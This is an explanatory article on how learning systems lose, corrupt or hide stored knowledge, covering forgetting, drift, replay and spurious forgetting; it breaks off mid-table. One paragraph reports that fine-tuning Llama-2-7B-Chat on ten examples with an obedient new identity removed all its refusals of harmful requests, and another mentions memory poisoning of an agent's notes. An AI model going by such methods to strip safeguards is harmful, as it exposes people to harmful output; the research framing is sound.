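# Memory integrity and self-verification in learning systems

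## What does a learning system store, and what would count as checking it?

Memory integrity means that a system's stored knowledge has not been damaged over time. Self-verification is the system's attempt to check this by its own means. Both are routine for an ordinary computer file, because a program can compare the file with a backup and report any difference. Learning systems are harder to check because they have to change in order to work. A neural network that is still training changes its contents with every round. An AI agent, which is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, also changes its contents as it keeps notes for later. Some of these changes are learning and some are damage, and a check has to distinguish them.

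### Where the knowledge is

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's output is useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article for general readers, equates learning with this adjustment and a model's knowledge with a snapshot of its weights. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the same billions of weights store both the capital of France and the rules of chess.

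A database keeps one entry per fact, which an engineer can find, read and correct. The numbers in a network include no such entry for "France: Paris". According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), knowledge does not typically sit in individual units, so researchers look for directions instead. The activity of a layer with *m* units is a list of *m* numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of *m* dimensions, and a particular direction of the arrow can stand for a particular concept. Only *m* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *m*, so a network can hold far more concepts than it has units. Researchers call this superposition. Directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other, so a change to one concept can also affect its neighbours. Under the model in *Predictable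 Confabulations* (2026), overlap becomes unavoidable once the facts in the training data outnumber the dimensions available for storing them.

A language model's storage capacity is also limited. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models of the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per weight, based on training hundreds of networks on increasingly large datasets until memorisation levelled off. At that rate, the largest of those networks, with 1.5 billion weights, can store roughly 675 megabytes.

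A language model may not store even a single fact in one place. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on one stored entry, a fact the model could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format the model had already mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, it was not. This share depends on the threshold for counting a fact as retrievable; for a larger model, it ranged from 33.5% to 50.3%.

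Elhelo and colleagues then searched other models for the components that mattered to one fact in one format. In one model, switching off such a set for facts about official languages cut performance on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%. Performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. A correct answer therefore shows less than it seems to, since a model may pass a multiple-choice test but fail an open question about the same fact.

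Besides its weights, a language model has a context window, which is all the text it can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives a maximum of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The window holds text word for word, but a new conversation starts without that text, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

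A memory store is text or records outside the weights that an agent writes and later reads back. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files that the model can create, read, edit and delete by sending requests to the surrounding application. The application carries out each request on storage that its owner controls and returns the result as text in the context window. Memory stores are still useful even with larger context windows. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists what a window lacks, including persistence between sessions, selective retrieval from months of history, and controls over deletion and access.

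*AI Meets Brain* (2025) uses the same division into weights, context window and external store. *Learning to Remember* (2026) instead groups a model's temporary activity with its weights. The three-way division is more useful for questions about damage because each of the three places fails differently.

### One assistant, five failures

A heating-repair firm might use an assistant whose developer trains its weights further once a month on new manuals and recent job reports. Between updates the weights stay fixed, and the assistant keeps a file of notes on customers, which it reads at the start of each job and revises at the end. In May it can state, from a manual in its training data, that an old boiler called the K20 operates at 1.5 bar. Its notes record that Mrs Okafor has a K20 running at 1.5 bar, and that she likes morning visits except on Thursdays, when she has dialysis.

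After the June update, with the notes file closed, the assistant gets the K20's pressure wrong. A fall in performance on earlier material after learning something new is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. The cause could be erasure, where the information is no longer in the system, or loss of access (also called spurious forgetting), where the weights still hold the information but the system no longer produces it. The wrong answer looks the same either way, so a tester has to try other ways of getting the fact out, such as rephrasing the question or supplying the manual's page up to the missing number and letting the model complete the sentence. If one of these works, that is good evidence that the fact survived. A failed attempt shows little because another might have worked, though the case for erasure gets stronger as more attempts fail. Testers also need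 the May result to tell whether the assistant lost the figure or never had it.

Drift is gradual change through many small updates or rewritings, and it is easiest to see in the notes file, which the assistant condenses as it grows. Through a series of legitimate edits, "Mornings, except Thursdays (dialysis)" becomes "mornings, not Thursdays" and, some weeks later, "prefers mornings". *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes unrecoverable loss of detail as inevitable when a system summarises its history. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing outdated notes, says that repeated rewriting by a language model may also introduce errors. Detecting drift requires comparing the current note with its first version or with the conversation behind it, because the changes from one day to the next are small and each has a reason.

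Corruption is a change that no legitimate learning or writing step made. In the standard encoding of text, one flipped bit on a disk can turn the character 5 into a 7, and so 1.5 bar into 1.7. An intruder might also change the firm's bank details in the file, which is one form of what security researchers call memory poisoning. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses the word "corruption" for causes ranging from tampering and malicious software to human error and lightning. The cause often matters little for detection, because an exact comparison with a saved copy, or with a short fingerprint computed from it, will show the difference, provided that the checker also has a list of the legitimate edits made since. The same method works on the assistant's weights between updates. It is nearly useless across an update, because training may have shifted almost every number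 for good reasons, and the comparison doesn't show which of those shifts made the assistant lose the K20.

In July another firm replaces Mrs Okafor's boiler, but the assistant's note and every backup of it are unchanged. The note is now stale knowledge, meaning content that was stored faithfully but has since become false. Only outside information, such as a phone call or a look in the cellar, can expose the error, and even then the agent may not conclude that the note is out of date. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which new evidence conflicts with a stored belief, and found that models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question. An assistant could make this mistake when a customer asks when "the K20" is due for its service. Deleting the note would be the wrong fix because, as *PACMI* points out, stale memories can remain valid as historical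 records. Someone may need to know that Mrs Okafor had a K20 in May to make sense of an old invoice.

### Sameness, usability and truth

"Is my memory intact?" can mean "Are the contents the same as before?", "Can I still use them?" or "Are they true?" Official vocabulary does little to separate these meanings. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions of "integrity", some about unauthorised modification and others about the accuracy or correctness of information. Shirey uses "data integrity" to mean that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost in an unauthorised or accidental way. This concerns whether the values stay constant, not what they represent. Shirey calls the accuracy of the underlying information "correctness integrity", but warns that this term is neither well known nor precisely defined.

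A stored record can match its original exactly and still be false. If the assistant misheard a technician and originally wrote "1.9 bar", every later comparison with the original note will confirm 1.9, and more careful backups will make the error more likely to persist. It is just as common for a note to be right but no longer match its backup because somebody has corrected it.

A learning system can fail to use information that it still stores intact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that supplied the original text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer all four questions about it, two in each direction ("which band first played at this club?" as well as "where did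 this band first play?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success is enough for a fact to count as "encoded" and one failure rules out "known". But the definitions do not explain why the gap between popular and rare facts was so much wider in recall than in encoding. The weights were the same throughout. Notes have a similar problem, because an unaltered note does not help the assistant if the model overlooks it in a crowded context window.

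Ho, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Memory*, distinguish retaining knowledge from that knowledge remaining valid. They argue that a system may perfectly preserve what it learned even though conditions no longer justify it. Their example is a robot that has learned to tell a red ball from a blue box by colour. When the light fails and only depth or heat sensors remain reliable, the robot still has categories that nothing it can now observe supports. They prove that if the evidence supports different distinctions under two conditions, no fixed set of categories can exactly match both sets of distinctions, because the two sets would then have to be identical.

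Validity in this sense is close to truth but not identical to it. The ball is still red in the dark, and memory is useful largely because it keeps distinctions that the senses no longer show. Ho and colleagues allow for this by proposing a memory that records how belief was spread among possibilities that current observation cannot separate, so that the system can recover the distinction later. In the heating firm's records, a note can lose support before it goes stale. If nobody has visited Mrs Okafor for six years, the note about her boiler may well be true, but very little now supports it.

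### The four parts of a check

Every test so far needs something to read, a reference, a way to compare the two, and a part that carries out the comparison. When a program checks the notes against a backup, it reads the file and compares it character by character with the backup, which is the reference. When the assistant rings Mrs Okafor, the reference is her boiler, as she describes it, and the assistant judges whether her description agrees with the notes.

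Security engineers use a similar division of parts for devices whose software must be checked remotely. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes the environment being examined, the environment that measures it, the reference values, and a verifier that appraises the result. In its main example, a computer starting up, a program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's core. Normally each layer measures the next one rather than itself, and the bootloader must not be able to alter what the read-only program recorded about it. Nothing comes before the read-only program, so someone outside, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

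The arrangement suggests asking where each part of a check is stored and whether the damage in question could reach it there. Trusted memory is the storage that the check assumes is safe from that damage. Whether the assumption holds depends on the threat. A backup on a second disk is safe from the failure of the first disk, but it is no safer than the original from an intruder who has the password to both.

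In the K20 example, the assistant quizzes itself after the June update, produces "1.9 bar", and considers whether that is right. The answer, the standard of correctness and the judgement all come from the June weights, so if training replaced one figure with another, the answer and the standard changed together and will agree. If the assistant had instead written its May answers into the notes file, training could not change that reference, but the June weights would still read the notes and decide whether the two answers match. A separate program could make that comparison for a pressure reading. Free-form answers are harder for a program to compare, and leaving the judgement to the model has worked poorly in at least one case. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 as its own evaluator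 could not reliably separate correct from flawed outcomes.

The reading step can also introduce errors. An assistant with a memory store like the one Anthropic describes receives only the text that the application returns from disk. If the application serves the wrong file, the comparison can work correctly on the wrong text. The comparison itself may also miss some errors. Shirey gives the example of a single check bit that records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even, which catches one flipped bit but misses two. Phoning Mrs Okafor avoids most of these problems because no fault in the assistant can change which boiler is in her cellar, although the assistant still gets her phone number from the notes.

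## Why does learning new things damage old knowledge?

A neural network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce errors on the examples it is given. If those examples don't cover the old knowledge, nothing prevents the adjustments from damaging it. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this damage can be by teaching a small network to add.

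*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which a network learned 17 sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. It then trained on 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds, its score on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first list, but gradually.

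In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on two lists of word pairs. It learned both lists when they mixed them together, so it was large enough to hold all the pairs. Its recall of the first list collapsed only when they trained it on one list and then the other.

### Two weights, two tasks

A network with two weights is enough to reproduce the effect. Its output is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

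where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. Suppose that training has settled on w = (1, 1), which gets this right. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0. The network currently answers 1, so it has something to learn.

Training calculates the slope of the squared error with respect to each weight, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The slope for each weight is 2 × (output − target) × the weight's input. On task B, the slope starts at 2 for w₁ and is 0 for w₂, because x₂ is 0. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and eventually approaches 0, while w₂ stays at 1. At w = (0, 1), the answer to task B is correct, but the answer to task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

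The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. Training on B could not find them because w₂ has no effect on B's output, so B's error is the same at (0, 1) as at (0, 2). Only an example from A, or a substitute for one, could have shown the difference. The heating firm's assistant can forget the K20's pressure in the same way. If the June manuals never mention the K20, the assistant's answer for its pressure can change without adding to the training error.

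If a third task required the input (0, 1) to produce 1, w₂ would have to be 1, but tasks A and B together require it to be 2. No pair of weights satisfies all three tasks, so the network would get at least one wrong however carefully it was trained.

Because the damage comes from different items sharing weights, many early remedies were meant to reduce that sharing. French describes networks in which only a few units respond to each input, so new learning disturbs fewer of the old patterns. These networks forgot less but handled unseen examples worse, because shared weights let a network apply what it learns from one example to others.

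### How far training moves the model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets. They compared two ways of teaching a trained model something new. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning barely changed the benchmark scores. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but reduced the benchmark scores much more, most sharply after training on mathematics.

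The best predictor they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the fine-tuned model, then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this over questions from the new task. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it becomes large when the fine-tuned model almost never gives answers that the original gave often. If the original split its answers evenly between two options and the new model splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

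To test the idea with little compute, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. The digit task was to tell even from odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of answers were correct. Results from both training methods fell on a single curve when forgetting on the clothing pictures was plotted against KL divergence. That curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in the language models. In the small network, the total change in the weights accounted for only 34%, and changes in the network's internal activity accounted for 52–55%.

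Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the set of correct digit labels calculated to move the network least. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the solution it reaches rather than from the method itself.

It tends to end up nearby because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling the rest gives 75% and 25%, which is a perfect score with the old preference intact. An answer key that lists only the second answer also leads to a perfect score, but it has to push that answer from 20% to 100%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scoring converges on the perfect-scoring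 model closest to the starting point. (The proof measures closeness with the two models swapped in the formula, a version that predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.)

Other experiments support this account. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing*, which tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights, and traced this to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had generated before training still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it considerably. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably closer to the large model's.

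Even so, divergence on the new task cannot determine forgetting by itself. In the two-weight network, (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same output on task B, so no comparison on B's input can distinguish them, even though only (0, 2) retains task A. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to forgetting, since (0, 2) is farther than (0, 1) from the starting point (1, 1).

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old tasks. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an image-and-text model, on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. With the strongest standard reinforcement learning method they tried, accuracy averaged 70.1% when measured just after each task and 55.9% at the end of the sequence. Supervised fine-tuning dropped further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. Luo and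 colleagues suspect that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because they used older benchmarks, and the models may already have been trained on similar material.

They also prove a limit on the damage:

fall in average score on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old task. The guarantee holds, but it is weak for long answers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and answers can be 1,000 tokens long, a divergence of 0.001 per token still allows the score to fall by up to 0.71.

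Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task rather than on old ones because a large model has too many old abilities to list, let alone test. Divergence on the new task is therefore a useful warning of forgetting during training, but it does not show which abilities have survived.

### Words missing from the new data

KL divergence describes how a model's answers have changed, but it doesn't show which weights were responsible for the damage. To find out, Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, held one group of weights fixed at a time and measured how much less the model forgot. In their main test, they trained existing language models on Korean text, then checked how well the models still predicted English and computer code.

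Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings. These are lists of numbers, one per vocabulary token, that the model uses to score each token as a candidate for the next word. In five of six models, fixing the part of the output embeddings that received the weakest training signals removed 31–51% of the forgetting without harming the learning of Korean. Fixing the corresponding part of the input embeddings, which represent tokens as the model reads them, made almost no difference.

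When a model learns to predict text, training raises the score of the token that comes next at each position and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Training on Korean text therefore only lowers the scores of English words that never appear in it. Each change is tiny, but the changes all point in much the same direction, so they add up.

Adam, a widely used training algorithm, then magnifies them. It sets the size of each step by

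step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's recent slopes, √v reflects their typical size, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If every slope is about 10⁻⁷ in the same direction, m and √v are both about 10⁻⁷, and the weight moves at roughly 90% of the full learning rate despite the weak signal. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts the step to about a thousandth of the learning rate. Weights with strong signals lose much less.

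In the two-weight network, w₂ didn't change because task B never used it. But in a language model's output layer, a token's weights can change even if the token never appears in the new data.

Han and colleagues therefore raised ε for the output layer alone. Across seven models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, this removed 39–68% of the forgetting. An eighth, smaller model became unstable at its usual learning rate, so they reported it separately. In two of six runs with one of the models, the change removed little of the forgetting and the model also learned less Korean. Changing the affected embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, so the protection has to be in place while the model is learning.

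A developer can estimate part of this risk before training by counting how many of the tokens needed for the old material are rare in the new data. For one model with 410 million weights, 34% of the needed tokens were rare in new mathematical text, 56% in code and 63% in Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 nats of extra prediction error. A developer can use the count to rank datasets for a given model, but not to predict how much the model will forget. The count is also less helpful when the new data uses familiar words. After training on English instructions, most of the forgetting that Han and colleagues could locate came from deeper in the network, in weights that also carried the new learning.

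### Protecting important weights

One earlier remedy is to make important weights harder to change. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, the developer estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and adds a penalty for moving it:

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ Fₖ(wₖ − w̃ₖ)²

Here w̃ₖ is the weight's old value, Fₖ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance estimate comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weight affects the model's output probabilities.

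In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to task A, so each gets an importance of 1. With λ = 2, training on B settles at w = (0.5, 1). The network outputs 1.5 on task A, where the correct answer is 2, and 0.5 on task B, where it is 0. The penalty produces this compromise even though w = (0, 2) would solve both tasks perfectly. It treats each weight separately, so it cannot represent that lowering w₁ does no harm to task A if w₂ rises by the same amount. A fuller version of the penalty, with an entry for every pair of weights, would allow the move to (0, 2), but for a model with a billion weights it would need a billion billion entries.

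*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a simplified one-layer language model learns facts. It concludes that penalties of this kind change how fast the model forgets but not the state it finally settles into, which mixing in old examples does change. The analysis rests on strong simplifications, and Luo and colleagues have since had good results with a penalty of their own. Their method records which weights moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them. On the five-task sequence it finished with an average accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best standard method. Accuracy fell to 57.4% when they replaced their penalty with a squared penalty on the same weights, which penalises many small changes only lightly.

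### Replay

Replay deals with the missing information directly, by training on old examples alongside new ones. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the combined objective as

L_total = L_downstream + λ · L_replay

where L_downstream is the error on the new material, L_replay is the error on the old material, and λ sets how much the old material counts. In the two-weight network, the old example adds a cost whenever w₁ + w₂ is not 2. As w₁ falls, this cost pushes w₂ up, and training reaches (0, 2) for any positive λ.

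Developers often no longer have the old data or are not allowed to use it. Marek and colleagues found that a language model can supply a substitute, because it has learned to produce text resembling its training data. Before an update, they copy the model and keep the copy's weights fixed. The copy generates text, and the model being updated is trained to keep predicting that text as the copy does.

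In the first test of training on generated examples, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding but keeping only the last three digits. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time a new one began. When training included examples generated by a copy of the model frozen before each new task, the model forgot none of the earlier tasks.

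In a larger test, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Meta has not published the model's original training data, so the researchers generated substitute text by giving the model only the marker that opens a document and letting it continue. It produced the beginnings of research articles, fairy tales and computer programs. Ordinary training on Verilog lowered the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. When the researchers penalised KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model on the generated text, the drop almost disappeared.

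The penalty worked just as well on text from OLMo 3, another developer's public training collection. Training the model to predict the OLMo text instead made it forget more than it did with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was learning another new body of text, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its existing predictions.

A frozen copy serves as a reference, and it preserves mistakes along with everything else, as a backup of the notes file does. It also protects knowledge unevenly. If none of the generated text is about old boilers, knowledge of the K20's pressure gets little direct protection.

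Replay also cannot create storage space. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on a mixture of English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish alone. A model that had seen about 20 tokens of text per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. With a weak penalty, it learned the Spanish but forgot a lot of English, while a strong penalty protected its English but kept it from reaching the target in Spanish. The two-weight network with three incompatible tasks has the same problem. Commercial models may have it too, since developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to reduce running costs. Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

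When a model has spare capacity, the learning rate (the size of each training step) becomes important. In one set of experiments, smaller steps reduced forgetting, but halving the step size roughly doubled the number of steps needed, and the benefit eventually levelled off. Replay allowed large steps with little forgetting, which made training faster.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and added only one new task. The Verilog result suggests that the method also works on a model people use, but not that it would keep working through years of monthly updates.

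### Learning from one's own output

Training a model on text that it wrote itself may sound dangerous, because of a well-known failure called model collapse. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe it as the decline of a generative model, one that produces text or images, when each generation trains on more and more output from earlier generations. They write the training data for round t as

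Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) · D₀ + λₜ · pₜ

where D₀ is the original human data, pₜ is the output of the current model, and λₜ is now the share of the mixture that comes from the model.

Rare material is usually lost first. Suppose that 1% of a model's output is about old boilers, and its developer trains the next model only on 100 documents sampled from that output. The chance that none of the 100 mentions an old boiler is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model cannot learn the subject, and its own output will not bring the subject back. Larger samples slow the process, but each model is still trained on its predecessor's chance errors. Limits on what the network can represent and imperfections in training add further errors. In the simplest mathematical version, with no human data after the first round, the model eventually produces only one output.

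*Context Collapse* (2026) reports that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues distinguished an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, from a late stage, in which the output loses the variety of the original data. The drift can also make the output spread out instead of narrowing. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found this in an experiment on diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, when each round included too little fresh data.

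Replay from a frozen copy differs from this loop in several ways. The new material still comes from outside the model. The old knowledge is already in the weights when the update begins, so the generated text only has to preserve it, not rebuild it. Because the copy is frozen, mistakes made while updating the model cannot alter the reference it is compared with. The KL penalty also uses the copy's probabilities for every possible next token, which are much less subject to chance than a single sampled token.

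These protections apply within a single update. If the heating firm's developer freezes a new copy every month, the June copy contains any errors introduced that month, and the July update will preserve them along with the correct knowledge. After a year, a fact from the original training has passed through twelve copies, and the process begins to resemble the loop that leads to collapse. Marek and colleagues' four-task model went through only three such handovers.

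Keeping some original data would break the chain. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if generated data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. The developer could also keep the May copy and use it every month for everything the assistant knew in May. This would require storing a second full set of weights that later training leaves unchanged.

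## Is forgotten knowledge erased or only out of reach?

Erasure and loss of access both cause wrong answers, but they need different repairs. If the June update erased the K20's pressure from the model's weights, the heating firm's developer has to teach the model the figure again from the manual. If the weights still hold the figure, a different prompt or a small correction may bring it back.

In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning can hide abilities without removing them. As O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) describe the hypothesis in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, a model infers its task from each prompt, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. An assistant fine-tuned on customer complaints might then treat a question about boiler pressure as a complaint and apologise. Kotha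 and colleagues found that lost abilities returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Huashan Sun and colleagues restored earlier behaviour by adding part of the reasoning, or even a meaningless suffix, to the prompt. A meaningless suffix can't give the answer away, as part of the reasoning could, so the model must already have had the ability.

### Recovery through brief retraining

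Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea with invented people, whose details a model could know only from training. They trained a language model from scratch on 100,000 of these people, with six details each, such as birthday, birth city and employer. They taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

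To test how much knowledge remained, the researchers took saved versions of the model, retrained them on half of the original question data and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the held-back half was nearly 100% for the version saved at 150 steps and 96% for the final version. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the retraining could not have supplied these answers and only restored the model's ability to give them.

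Zheng and colleagues also report a recovery from ten examples, but that evidence is weaker. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted every harmful request in a standard test until the researchers trained it on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, after which it resisted none. Training it on ten examples of refusals restored its resistance to about 99% of the requests. But refusing is a single habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that never had it. To rule this out, researchers would need to train a model without safety training on the same ten examples.

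### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

A model can also regain old facts while training only on new ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people. They randomly split the possible answers to each question into two halves, one for group A and the other for group B. If Leeds was a possible hometown in group A, nobody in group B came from Leeds. The researchers then trained the model on 500 new people, with no replay.

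When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they all came from B's half, recall of B stayed high at first, but recall of A fell sharply to 12%, partly recovered, and then declined again. In a second version of the network, which included another type of layer common in language models, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, returned to 93%, and later declined to 75%. The model never saw group A again, so the recovery had to come from information that remained in the network after recall fell.

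That information was still visible in the answer scores. At the first network's lowest point, the correct answer ranked first within A's half for 86% of A's facts. Each half held roughly 60 to 110 possible answers, so chance alone would have given 1% or 2%.

Suppose someone in group A comes from Leeds, and the model gives Leeds a score of 5 and every other city a score of 1. If the new training adds 6 to every city in B's half, which includes Bristol, then Bristol scores 7 and the model answers "Bristol". Leeds still scores higher than every other city in A's half, so subtracting 6 from B's cities would restore the right answer. If training had instead lowered Leeds to 1, it would have the same score as the other cities in A's half, and no such correction could identify it.

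### How a shared shift hides old facts

To explain why training adds this kind of shift and later withdraws it, Palit and colleagues built a minimal associative memory. This is a small network that maps a key, which represents the subject of a question, to an answer. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

where μ is a component that all keys share, eᵢ is a random part specific to the fact, and α sets how much of the key is shared. Questions about hometowns, for example, resemble one another whatever name they contain. The network multiplies the key by a first set of weights to get an internal state hᵢ, rescales that state to a fixed length, and multiplies it by a second set of weights to score the answers. The rescaling step is called normalisation, and every transformer includes it.

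Training on a new fact j also moves the internal state of an old fact i, in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The random parts are almost at right angles to one another, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. To a good approximation, each old state therefore moves at the rate

dhᵢ/dt = −α · δ

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on i, so all the old states move together. At the start, the model spreads its guesses about new people over both halves of the answers. If the correct answers all lie in B's half, the errors push in a common direction, towards that half. If they come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel and there is no collapse.

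Normalisation first strengthens the shift and later reverses it. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the part of a state that distinguishes one fact from another. After rescaling, the distinguishing part has a relative size of σ/√(s² + σ²). With σ = 1, this is 1 when there is no shift and about 0.32 when s = 3. Early in training, the new facts' distinguishing parts point to wrong answers, so shrinking them reduces the error and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, those parts point to the right answers. Shrinking them now does harm, so training reduces the shift. In symbols,

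ds/dt = α√d · σ(σp − sq) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is the number of dimensions, p measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current guesses, and q measures the same for the distinguishing parts. At first p is positive and q is negative, so both terms increase s. When the guesses have moved to B's half, p falls to nearly zero, and the shift starts to shrink once q turns positive. Without normalisation the equation becomes ds/dt = αp. It then has no term that pulls the shift back, and in that version group A never recovers.

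The random parts of two keys are not exactly at right angles, so each new fact also moves each old fact slightly in its own direction. No term in the equations undoes these movements, and they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. At the lowest point of the collapse in the minimal model, deleting the shared part of the weight change raised recall of A from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same deletion raised it from 55% to only 91%, because fact-specific changes had by then damaged some of the facts.

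Replaying a few old facts protects access to the rest but does little for their individual content. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts in the minimal model, the lowest recall of the other facts was 50%, up from 17% without replay, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

### Restoring facts in a pretrained model

In the small transformer, the researchers subtracted the average change in answer scores across all of A's facts of one type. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. A pretrained language model answers old questions in many forms, so there is no single group of scores to average. For OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, they edited the weights instead. They compared each weight matrix with its value before fine-tuning and removed the strongest single direction of the change.

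At the start, the model recalled 87% of the 422 tracked facts. In one run it learned about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages. In another it learned which companies make certain real products.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled, without and with the edit | New facts recalled, without and with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28%, 77% | 3%, 1% |
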